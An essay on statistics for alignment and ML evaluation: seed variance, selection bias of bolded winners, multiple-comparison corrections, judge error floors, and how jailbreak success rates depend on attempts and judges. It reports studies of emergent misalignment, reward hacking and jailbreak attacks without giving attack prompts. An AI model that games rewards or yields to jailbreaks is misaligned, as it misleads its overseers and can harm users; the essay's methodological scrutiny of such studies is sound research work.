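*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats runs only for its own method, SamPO, a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) meant to stop models from becoming long-winded. With three seeds, the iterative version of SamPO scored 35.14, 34.41 and 34.01 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval measure, and the main table uses the highest score. DPO has only one run, which scored 23.20.

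The missing DPO runs hardly matter when the lead is about 11 points. Missing runs would matter in closer comparisons, such as the basic version of SamPO against SimPO (32.01 to 31.29), where Lu and colleagues give a single score for each. Readers can't safely assume that the baseline varies as little as the new method. In the GAPO experiment, SimPO's standard deviation was 1.37, almost twice GAPO's, although with three runs each, that difference could be due to chance.

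Researchers disagree about whether to measure variation over seeds. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) describes a dispute in language processing between researchers who want significance tests based on several training runs and Steven Bethard, who argues that the seed is a setting to optimise like any other. Bethard's position makes sense for a company that will release one model. It can train ten, choose the best on separate validation data, and report that model's test score. But a paper that recommends a training method makes a claim about the results other people will get when they use it, and they won't have the same lucky run.

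### What a signal-to-noise ratio leaves out

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) also used three seeds. Its method, CU-DPO, replaces the usual better-or-worse labels with graded scores, and trains a model first to choose a problem-solving strategy and then to carry it out well. The main tests are in mathematics, so the results are evidence about preference training, not safety.

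They divide the gain by the standard deviation over seeds, get ratios from 9.8 to 15.2, and take this as confirmation that the improvements are highly stable. The ratio suggests that the result would survive retraining, but it doesn't account for the number of seeds, so two runs and a hundred runs can give the same figure. It also doesn't account for the choice of test problems, which is a much bigger omission here.

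Each test set has 150 problems. On DeepMath, DeepSeek-R1 8B scored 69.8% after CU-DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over seeds. The standard error over problems is √(0.698 × 0.302 / 150), or 3.7 points, about twelve times as large. Ordinary DPO with better-or-worse labels scored 65.3%, so the gain is 4.5 points, or about seven problems. The interval for that gain is 3.4 to 5.6 points over training runs. Over problems, it would be about −1.7 to 10.7 if the two models' scores were as strongly correlated as A's and B's in the invented example.

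CU-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all 21 combinations of seven models and three test sets, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than a single comparison would be. But the combinations share 450 problems, so they aren't 21 independent confirmations.

Mohsin and colleagues describe the untrained baseline as a single deterministic evaluation, which on 150 problems should give a whole number of correct answers. But 20 of the 21 baseline percentages don't correspond to a whole number of problems. DeepSeek's 64.2%, for instance, would be 96.3 problems. The tests may not have had 150 problems, or the scores may be averages, and in either case the standard errors above would change.

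The paper's p-values are too small for significance tests on three seeds. It reports p-values below 0.0001 for all 21 tests, with t-values between 14.6 and 18.7. With three seeds, those t-values correspond to p-values between 0.003 and 0.005, so none of the results would be significant at the paper's own threshold of 0.0024, which is corrected for running 21 tests. A p-value of 0.0001 would require a t-value of about 100.

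### An average over models

Suppose a paper applies a new method to three models, and their safety scores change by +8, +6 and −2 points, for a mean of +4. Each change has a standard error of 3 points, computed over items.

If the claim is about these three models, the only uncertainty comes from measuring each one. The standard error of the mean is 3 / √3 = 1.7, and the interval is 0.6 to 7.4, so the method helped these models on average.

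To make a claim about models in general, we have to treat the three models as a sample. The standard deviation of their effects is 5.3, the standard error is 5.3 / √3 = 3.1, and with the multiplier of 4.30 the interval is −9 to 17, so the average effect on other models could be harmful. The range for a single new model is wider, at about −22 to 30.

The first calculation treats the models as fixed effects, and the second treats them as random effects. The first is correct for a company that runs only those three models. A paper that recommends the method more widely needs the second, but three models are rarely enough to support a firm conclusion.

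Cho and colleagues' main table allows both benchmarks to be checked in this way. These are GAPO's gains over SimPO, with one run for each model:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 95% interval, models as random effects | 1.4 to 4.1 | −1.7 to 7.8 |

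The mean gains on the two benchmarks are almost the same, but only the AlpacaEval gains are consistent across models. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-Base accounts for more than half of the total gain. Even the first interval applies at best to open models of about this size, because the four tested are not a random sample and include no large models. Some of the spread will also come from luck in training, and one run per model isn't enough to separate that from real differences between models.

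On three test sets similar to its training data, CU-DPO's average gain over the untrained baseline is between 5.8 and 6.3 points for all seven models. On three tests less similar to the training data, the gain averages 1.9 points and ranges from 0.2 to 3.0, with the two smallest gains on Mistral models. Like clustered items, models from the same family tend to give similar results, so seven models from five families provide less information than seven unrelated ones. The table of results over three seeds covers only the tests similar to the training data, where gains varied least across models.

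Sometimes the choice of model reverses the result. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 8.1 points on Llama-3-Instruct 8B (31.3 to 23.2) but lost by 7.2 on Tulu 2 13B (7.8 to 15.0). SimPO used different settings for the two models, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a paper that tested only one of these models would have reported a clear win for one method or the other.

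Models trained with the same method can also differ in other ways that affect their scores. Lu and colleagues also tested the public version of Llama-3-Instruct 8B trained with SimPO, which scored 43.4, compared with 31.3 for their own SimPO model. The public model's developers had used augmented training data. The 12-point difference is far larger than any seed effect in these papers.

### Languages as fixed or random

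Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos measured several sources of variation together, in a study of multilingual question answering that has nothing to do with alignment. They gave four models the same test in many languages, sampled five answers to each question, and resampled the questions with the bootstrap. They split the variance of a score into three parts:

total variance = variance between languages + variance from sampled responses + variance from test items

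The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which here measure how far the words in an answer overlap with the reference answer. The table gives each part as a standard deviation, with the last two averaged over languages:

| Model | Between languages | Test items | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.05 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Clarus 7B | 8.92 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 11.03 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
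| Aya Expanse 8B | 12.01 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

Clarus leads TowerInstruct by a mean of 6.7 points over six languages. It leads by 20.4 points in Hindi, 16.5 in Greek, 8.8 in Arabic and 5.2 in English, but trails by 4.0 in Chinese and 6.4 in German. The standard error of each gap is between 0.9 and 1.7 points. An error bar based only on test items would leave out nearly all of the variation between languages, which matters for some claims but not others.

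Treating the six languages as fixed, and the errors in different languages as independent, gives an interval of 5.7 to 7.8 for that lead, so Clarus is clearly better on average in these six. Treating the languages as a sample gives an interval of −4.5 to 18.0, so there is no good evidence that Clarus would be better on average in other languages. More questions per language would narrow the first interval but hardly change the second.

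Sälevä and colleagues suggest that resampling the tasks as well as the responses may better model how people will use a system. This seems right when a paper makes a general claim. But a safety team that checks refusals in the six languages its product supports can reasonably treat those languages as fixed.

### Emergent misalignment and steering

Some alignment results vary so much that an average describes them poorly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small, selected set of unrelated questions, but only about 6% of the time on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect also varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

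The rate of emergent misalignment depends on the questions, the model and the training run, so it has no single value. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the two seeds gave conflicting results for three of the 11 models, or 27%. The Wilson interval runs from 10% to 57%, so such conflicts could be fairly unusual or could happen more often than not. Sampling thousands more responses from the same trained models would not settle how common they are.

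In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the average change of −27.7 points in reward hacking (standard deviation 28.6) came from about 25 runs on five models. If all 25 runs were independent, the confidence interval would be about −40 to −16 points. If runs of the same model always gave the same result, there would be only five independent observations, and the interval would be about −67 to 11. The correct interval is between these two, and could be estimated if the paper listed each run's result with the model's name.

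A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make a behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, more or less likely. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect differed greatly between inputs, and that for several concepts it didn't carry over well to reasonable changes in the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of prompting the model when building the vectors. The vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

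An average can hide the inputs on which a vector backfires. If a vector moves the score 3 points in the right direction on 70% of inputs and 2 points in the wrong direction on the other 30%, the mean effect is +1.5. With enough inputs, the confidence interval around that mean will be very narrow, even though the vector backfires on almost a third of them. Reporting the share of inputs that move the wrong way would reveal the problem, and researchers already have the data to calculate it.

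### Hierarchical models

Once results vary by item, seed, prompt and model at the same time, separate formulas become awkward. A hierarchical model estimates all the sources together. For yes-or-no scores, a simple one is

log-odds of success = overall level + model effect + item effect

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model effects come from one bell curve and the item effects from another, and the analysis estimates the width of each curve along with the effects themselves. Researchers can add further terms for prompts, seeds or categories of harm.

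*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It uses Bayesian versions of these models for question-and-answer tests and for agents that carry out longer tasks. They recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each, where separate estimates would be very noisy.

Hierarchical models help with small evaluations by partly pooling the data, which moves each estimate toward the overall mean by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. In the example with effects of +8, +6 and −2, the variance between the observed effects is 28. Measurement error accounts for 3² = 9 of that, leaving 19 for real differences between models. Each estimate therefore keeps 19/28, or 68%, of its distance from the mean of 4, and the three effects become +6.7, +5.4 and −0.1. The apparent harm to the third model nearly disappears,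 since it was an extreme result in a noisy set and was probably partly bad luck.

Pooling can mislead if the third model really is different, for example because it is the only one that reasons at length before answering. Pulling its estimate toward those of models that don't resemble it would then hide a real harm. A hierarchical model also can't make up for having few groups. With only three models, the data provide very little information about the width of the bell curve, so a Bayesian answer will depend heavily on the prior. The results are more trustworthy when a paper shows that they hold under several reasonable priors.

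### Which repetitions to pay for

The question is older than language-model alignment. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) studied five deep-learning tasks and found that the sampling of the data, the random starting weights and the choice of settings all markedly affected results. An ideal comparison would repeat everything for each run, including the search for good settings. Few researchers have the computing power for that, so they usually search once and reuse the settings.

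Runs with the same settings share whatever luck there was in the search for those settings, and averaging more runs doesn't remove it. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying everything else at once, such as the data split, the order of examples and the starting weights, helps because the runs then have less in common. This brought the estimate closer to the ideal one, with about a fiftieth of the computation the ideal one needs. Holding those things fixed would only hide the variation they cause.

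Settings can matter more than seeds in preference training. Lu and colleagues tried five values of β, the number in DPO that controls how strongly training responds to the preference data. SamPO's length-controlled score after one epoch ranged from 26.7 to 33.1 across these values, while the scores from the three seeds of its iterative version differed by only 1.1 points. A baseline with an unsuitable β could therefore lose by several points on every seed, and the small standard deviation across seeds would make the loss look convincing.

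A team that can train five models per method could change the seed, the data order and the prompt wording each time. The spread across those runs would then reflect all three sources of variation, but the team couldn't tell which one caused it. To separate them, the team would have to vary each source while holding the others fixed, as Sälevä and colleagues did when they resampled questions for every set of sampled answers. Varying responses, items and prompt wordings requires no new training, so even a team with one trained model per method can measure how much those three affect the results.

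## Is the bolded method better than the others?

One method in a table of ten will have the highest score even if all ten are equally good. When authors pick the winner after seeing the scores, its score also tends to be too high, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for that.

### What choosing the maximum does

Suppose ten training methods would each score exactly 70% on an endless supply of items, and every measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. Some scores will land above 70 and some below, and the highest gets the bold type. For scores that follow a bell curve, Bajgar and colleagues calculate that the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The bold number will therefore be about 73.1, or 3.1 points too high. This is the selection bias of the best score, and it grows slowly with the number of methods:

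| Equally good methods | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

The gaps in such a table can look convincing. With ten equal methods, the top method leads the second by 1.1 points on average and the last by 6.2. An ordinary test comparing the first and last methods would give a p-value below 0.05 in about 63% of these tables, because it doesn't account for choosing the largest of the 45 gaps between pairs of methods.

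If the researchers tested the winning method again on new items, its expected score would be 70, the same as every other method's. A drop from its first score would not mean that anything had gone wrong in the second test.

The bias is smaller when all the methods answer the same items, because an easy set of items raises every score. If the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.66, as A's and B's do in the invented example, the winner's average excess falls from 3.1 points to 1.8. The bias is also smaller when one method is far ahead, because that method would have won with almost any set of items.

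Extra columns give each method more chances to win at least one. If five methods are equally good and six columns are independent, a given method has a 74% chance (1 − (4/5)⁶) of scoring highest in at least one column and a 34% chance of scoring highest in at least two. There is a 48% chance that some method wins at least half of the columns, so "best on three of six benchmarks" is weak evidence if the margins are small. Real columns usually share the same trained models and are not independent, which makes a method somewhat less likely to win at least one column by luck but more likely to win all of them.

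### Runs and settings behind the number

The table in the example shows all ten methods. Often, though, the selection happens earlier, when a team trains its method several times with different seeds or settings and reports the best result. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the expected best score then depends on the number of runs, which papers usually leave out.

If both methods get the same number of attempts, much of the advantage cancels. If they don't, it can look like progress. Cho and colleagues' three fresh training runs on Mistral show how much this can matter. On average, GAPO leads SimPO by 3.1 points. Comparing GAPO's best run with SimPO's average would give 3.9 points, and comparing GAPO's average with SimPO's best would give 1.5. (They did neither, and reported means for both methods.)

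Choosing the best run is reasonable for a company that will deploy one model, provided that it chooses on separate validation data. For bell-curve scores, the expected test score of the best of ten runs is then

mean test score + ρ × 1.54 × standard deviation of test scores

where ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. In some of the experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, ρ was almost zero, so choosing on validation data gained almost nothing. When ρ is high, the chosen model really is better than a typical one. Bajgar and colleagues propose estimating the expected best of a stated number of runs, from a larger number of actual runs, which would at least put all methods on the same footing.

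When authors choose to stop training can also affect which method looks better. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from outside alignment, in a field that trains groups of cooperating agents from recorded data. It compares two methods, each trained with ten seeds. The more complicated method was ahead after 25,000 steps, but simple imitation of the recorded behaviour was ahead after 50,000, so a paper could truthfully report either result.

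Their main experiment concerns weak baselines. They trained simple baselines on the datasets behind earlier papers, using ten seeds and keeping the settings fixed within each environment instead of tuning them for every scenario. A baseline matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. None of the five papers in their case study controlled how much tuning each method received.

The figure of 35 probably makes the baselines look slightly better than they are. Formanek and colleagues had two baselines for each type of problem and counted the better one on each dataset, which is the same kind of selection. The count also includes ties, and in some of them the test may have been too weak to detect a real difference. Still, many of the simple baselines beat the published methods by wide margins, and choosing between two baselines is unlikely to explain that.

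*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) finds a similar problem on a larger scale. A language model extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1% of the analysed papers, at least one method scored significantly below a result that another paper had already reported for it. A new method can easily get the best score, and so the bold type, if its authors run the older methods badly.

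That percentage probably overstates poor tuning. Ritzert compares each paper's score with the best in the literature, and the best of many reported scores will be high partly by luck. Ritzert also doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, and counts any difference as significant when neither paper gives a standard deviation. In 38.5% of cases, using the better recorded score would close at least half the gap between the old method and the best result on that dataset, which is better evidence of poor tuning.

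### Correcting for many comparisons

A p-value threshold of 0.05 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in one test. In six independent tests with no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. The two common kinds of correction for multiple tests control different error rates.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stop at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. With six tests, researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/6, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/6, and so on, then count as significant every result up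 to the last one that passes.

Here are six invented p-values, one for each column in which a new method beats a baseline:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.032 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.046 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.460 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the six wins are significant without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm suits a paper whose main claim would be wrong if any one of its wins were false. Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, is more useful for screening, for example when researchers test 300 steering vectors and will follow up on the promising ones, so a few false leads do little harm.

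Researchers also have to decide which tests belong to the set. A paper that named its method in advance and compares it with four baselines in six columns has 24 tests. If the authors would have promoted whichever of the five methods scored best, all ten pairs of methods count in each column, which makes 60 tests. Seeds, settings and columns that the authors tried and dropped belong in the count too, but readers can't include them.

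Correcting for multiple comparisons changes which differences count as significant, but it doesn't change their measured size. The winning method's score can be inflated even if its lead remains significant after a Holm correction. The simplest remedy is to retest the chosen method on items that weren't used to choose it.

### Are the claimed gains large enough to detect?

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, were early to treat bold type as part of a scientific claim. They read 14 papers that reported strong results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and recorded 119 comparisons of accuracy. They counted 57 of these as claims of improvement because those papers' authors had both bolded the result and called it the state of the art.

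Card and colleagues then estimated each comparison's power, which is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally want at least 80%. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and the item-level answers weren't available, so Card and colleagues used data on ten other models to predict how often each pair of models would agree. They estimated that 46% of the reported improvements had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest gain that the test could reliably detect. For example, on a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, the average gain was 0.63 points, and the smallest reliably detectable gain was 1.62. On the other datasets, the average gain was large enough to detect reliably.

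Low power also exaggerates the results that reach significance. In their illustration, 65% of all people prefer system B. A study of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of a significant result, because at least 18 of the 25 have to choose B. Among the significant studies, the average share preferring B is 76%. If only significant results are published, readers will think B's advantage is much larger than it is.

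*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent and covers benchmarks that a language model scores. It is more relevant to alignment because MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which are scored this way, are standard tests for preference training. However, its sample isn't limited to alignment papers, and it gives no separate figure for them.

The audit began with 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026. Anand sampled 320, a language model successfully coded 312, and 227 of those used a judge to compare systems. From these papers he recovered 157 usable headline improvements. Sixty were on rating scales he could convert to a range of 0 to 5, 53 were differences in win rate, and 44 were on scales he could not convert and left out.

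One study estimated an error floor, the smallest gap between two systems that would exceed 1.96 standard errors. Nine judge models each rated the responses of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times. The floor accounts for variation across items, variation across repeated ratings, and disagreement between judges about particular systems. A smaller experiment gave the floor for win rates.

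| Published improvements | Number | Median gain | Error floor with one judge | Below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench ratings, on a 0–5 scale | 17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 17 |
| All convertible ratings, on a 0–5 scale | 60 | 0.28 | 0.41 to 0.61 | 60–73% |
| Win rates, in percentage points | 53 | 7.0 | about 10 | 37 (70%) |

The first row is the most reliable because it compares MT-Bench gains with a floor Anand measured for MT-Bench. Most of the 60 gains come from tests whose floors nobody has measured, and Anand treats 60–73% as an upper bound. A gain below the floor may still be real, but the experiment isn't precise enough to show it.

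How high the floor should be depends on the claim. Anand treats the judge as one draw from a panel of possible judges, which is right for the claim that language-model judges generally prefer a system. For the narrower claim that one named judge prefers it, disagreement between judges isn't part of the error. That disagreement makes up most of the win-rate floor, and by Anand's variance figures it would keep the floor at 9.2 points even with unlimited prompts. Removing it leaves a floor of about 3.4 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The median gain of 7 points is well above that, but GAPO's average gain of 3.1 points over SimPO would be just below it. On MT-Bench, the same adjustment gives a floor of roughly 0.26, still above the median gain of 0.17.

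Other choices could raise or lower the floors. Two versions of one model, trained with slightly different methods, probably vary less from item to item than the 42 systems in the study, which would lower the floor for many preference-training papers. But a true difference equal to Anand's floor would be significant only about half the time, and requiring 80% power, as Card and colleagues do, would raise every floor by about 43%. The measurements also have limited precision, since the ratings for Arena-Hard are based on 17 prompts and the win-rate experiment on about a dozen systems and four judges.

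Systems at the top of a ranking are even harder to tell apart. In Anand's data, neighbouring systems in the true top ten differed by about 0.01 points on the 0–5 scale. With one judge, the probability of ranking two neighbours in the wrong order was 45% to 49%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Most papers give too little information for readers to check their gains. Of the 227 papers, 91.2% name the judge and 70.0% give the number of items, but only 45.8% report any uncertainty and 19.8% say whether they repeated the evaluation. The disclosure table's caption gives the total as 92 papers, which seems to be left over from an earlier draft. All six percentages match whole numbers of papers out of 227, and several can't be produced from 92.

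Anand's 45.8% is much higher than the 16.0% that Bean and colleagues found among benchmark papers, but the two studies examined different kinds of paper and used different coding rules. Anand's abstract gives the share only as a range, from 46% to 67%.

### A lead on average and a lead on most tasks

A bold average can be free of noise and still support less than readers assume. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that people who read "state of the art" expect the model to be clearly ahead, to win on most tasks, and to stay ahead if the set of tasks changes slightly. Oh tests each of these for pairs of models on public leaderboards:

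- The effect size is the average difference between two models over tasks, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It should be above 0.2.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It should be above 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks that someone would have to remove to erase or reverse the lead. It should be above 20%.

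A pair is fragile if it fails at least one of the three. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or all 14 usable models for time-series forecasting. None of the leaderboards is about alignment.

| Leaderboard | Mean effect size | Mean win rate | Mean breakdown point | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.53 | 70% | 39% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 0.51 | 64% | 35% | 44% |
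| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 0.40 | 64% | 34% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 0.28 | 75% | 37% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 0.40 | 63% | 29% | 54% |
| TabArena, two classes (data tables) | 0.33 | 66% | 21% | 61% |
| TabArena, several classes | 0.32 | 60% | 28% | 59% |
| TabArena, numerical predictions | 0.28 | 60% | 30% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 0.33 | 64% | 22% | 62% |
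| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 0.23 | 54% | 17% | 75% |

Of all 1,702 pairs, 52% are fragile, which fits the abstract's "more than half". But the rate is below half on four of the ten leaderboards, including both language-model tests, which are the nearest to alignment work. The ten leaderboards also cover only seven benchmarks, because TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice, and those five leaderboards have the highest rates.

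The result for TabArena's numerical predictions is weak evidence about TabArena itself, because Oh averages raw errors over 13 datasets with different units. A dataset about house prices can therefore outweigh one about toxicity. TabArena's own leaderboard ranks models with a rating system based on pairwise wins, so some of the fragility comes from Oh's choice of average.

Oh also reports that the violation rates on MMLU stay about the same whether the analysis uses 7 subjects or all 57, and concludes that adding tasks won't solve the problem. This is largely because all three measures are shares or ratios, which don't systematically improve as the number of tasks grows, whereas a standard error shrinks. A model can therefore be almost certainly better on average and still lose on nearly half the tasks.

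Oh's tests need only the scores in a published table, so they are easy to try on examples closer to alignment:

| Comparison | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2 | 0.10 | 50% | 17% |
| Method A over method B in the first invented table | 0.58 | 67% | 67% |

Gemini's one-point lead fails all three tests. Gemini wins three domains and loses three, and without the mathematics domain, the Skywork model would be ahead. Weighting by prompts also reverses the order, as found earlier.

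Method A passes all three of Oh's tests, even though its average lead of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The tests treat each dataset score as exact, regardless of how many items it is based on. They are useful for checking whether an average describes most of the tasks, but they can't replace a confidence interval.

### Three rules for bold type

Papers usually bold the highest mean, so a lead of 0.1 points looks the same as a lead of 10.

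*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful rule in its tables for each dataset. Green marks the method with the best average. Bold marks every method that is not significantly worse than the best, according to a paired Wilcoxon test (based on the ranks of the differences) with a Holm correction. On a dataset about employee access at Amazon, for example, two methods with scores of 0.883 and 0.882 are both in bold, which shows that the first is not clearly better.

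In this invented example, five methods have the scores below, and the standard error of each method's difference from the top score is 1.5 points with 400 items and 3 points with 100 items.

| Method | Score | Highest mean | Not significantly worse, 400 items | Not significantly worse, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 71.0 | bold | bold | bold |
| W | 70.2 | | bold | bold |
| X | 69.5 | | bold | bold |
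| Y | 66.0 | | | bold |
| Z | 61.5 | | | |

Method Y gets bold type in the smaller experiment only because the test was weaker. A method that isn't significantly worse than the best one may still be worse. With 100 items, the 95% interval for V's lead over Y runs from −0.9 to 10.9 points, so Y could be as good as V or about 11 points worse. At the extreme, a Wilcoxon test on five paired training runs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, so this rule would put every method in bold regardless of the scores. To show that two methods are practically equal, a paper needs an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters.

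This weakness gives an author whose method is slightly worse than the best a reason to run a small test, since the method might lose its bold type in a larger one. Readers could easily spot this if papers printed each method's difference from the best, with its interval.

The third option, using no bold, avoids declaring a false winner. It suits tables of behavioural results, where the rows are models and no one is proposing a method. But readers will look for the highest number anyway, and a table with 80 entries and no guidance is hard to use. The TabArena rule seems better for large comparisons with many repeated measurements. With one run per method and no intervals, there's little basis for bolding anything, although bolding the highest mean does no harm if the caption says that bold marks only the highest number.

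### Headline numbers in abstracts

An abstract usually has room for only one or two results, so authors have to choose again, this time from the whole paper. GAPO's gains over SimPO on four models and two benchmarks range from −0.1 to 6.9 points, with a mean of 2.9. "Improves by up to 6.9 points" and "improves by 2.9 points on average" would both be true, but they would leave very different impressions. Even if the true gain were 2.9 points in all eight cases, with independent errors of 2 points, the largest observed gain would average about 5.7 points.

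A number can also depend on which questions the authors chose. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model showed the behaviour 20% of the time on the selected questions and 6% of the time on the broader set, so quoting only the 20% would make the behaviour seem more common than it is.

Claims without a number are common too. Oh searched the abstracts of papers at six large AI conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. In 2025, 5,974 of 20,610 abstracts (29%) contained one, and the share at individual conferences ranged from 20% to 41%. Oh describes these as claims of state-of-the-art performance, but the search also counts abstracts that say "we test state-of-the-art models", as a paper about safety failures naturally might. It also misses papers that use other words, like "the best performance". Oh would prefer phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark", with a win rate and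 an effect size.

The audits' abstracts should be read with the same care. Anand's describes "an audit of 628 arXiv papers", but 628 is the number his searches found, and the disclosure rates come from only 227. It also reports that all 17 MT-Bench gains fall below the floor. That result uses a generic scoring rubric and a panel of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak. With MT-Bench's own scoring template, the floor at 30 questions falls slightly on matched material, from 0.61 to 0.56. The median gain is 0.17, so most of the 17 gains would still be below the floor.

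## When can two judged success rates be compared?

A lead can hold up on fresh items and still be a lead on the wrong quantity. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods, which are attacks meant to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They used three open-weight models, the same 50 harmful requests for each, and three judges. One of the methods had these results:

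| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Attack success rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check for refusals | 144 | 96.0% | 91.5–98.2% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% | 54.7–70.0% |
| Qwen3 model with written criteria | 4 | 2.7% | 1.0–6.7% |

The intervals treat the 150 cases as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. But even much wider intervals wouldn't explain the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%, and testing more requests wouldn't close it.

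*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing two attack success rates: the estimands are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each reported rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. To conclude that the treatment is better, researchers have to generalise to other patients and defend survival as a measure of "better", since side effects and cost may matter too. If they had counted survivors after two years in one group and three years in the other, the comparison would be unfair however many patients were in the trial. No reasonable medical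 study would do this, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak papers often do something similar.

Their argument is about comparing rates. A red team can show that a weakness exists without a rate, by finding one way to make the model misbehave.

### How many attempts does the rate allow?

One published comparison on a Llama 2 model gave a new jailbreak method a success rate of 89% and an older method 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and used a scoring model to pick the one to judge, but they generated only one response with the older method. The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single response does.

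If every attempt at a request is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Attempts per request | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

The method is equally effective in every row, so a paper could raise its success rate from 1% to 60% just by allowing more attempts.

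The formula applies to one request at a time, and putting an average rate into it can give the wrong answer. Suppose each attempt on model P has a 1% chance of success for every request, while attempts on model Q succeed half the time for 2% of requests and never for the others. Both models have an average single-attempt success rate of 1%, but the average chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60% for P and 2% for Q. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. Across most of the generation settings they tried, the single-response rate stayed near 20%, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses varied much more, because the settings changed how the successes were spread over requests.

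An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with a baseline that gets just as many. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts each, against a baseline of one response to each unmodified request. On one Llama 2 model, the baseline's success rate was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline with 50 responses per request, using generation settings they chose, and got 83%. The best of the 17 methods had a success rate of 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the better methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

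Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger change. When a Llama 2 model gave one response to each of the 50 unmodified requests, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the keyword check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One author read the responses and, without formal criteria, put the rate at about 42%.

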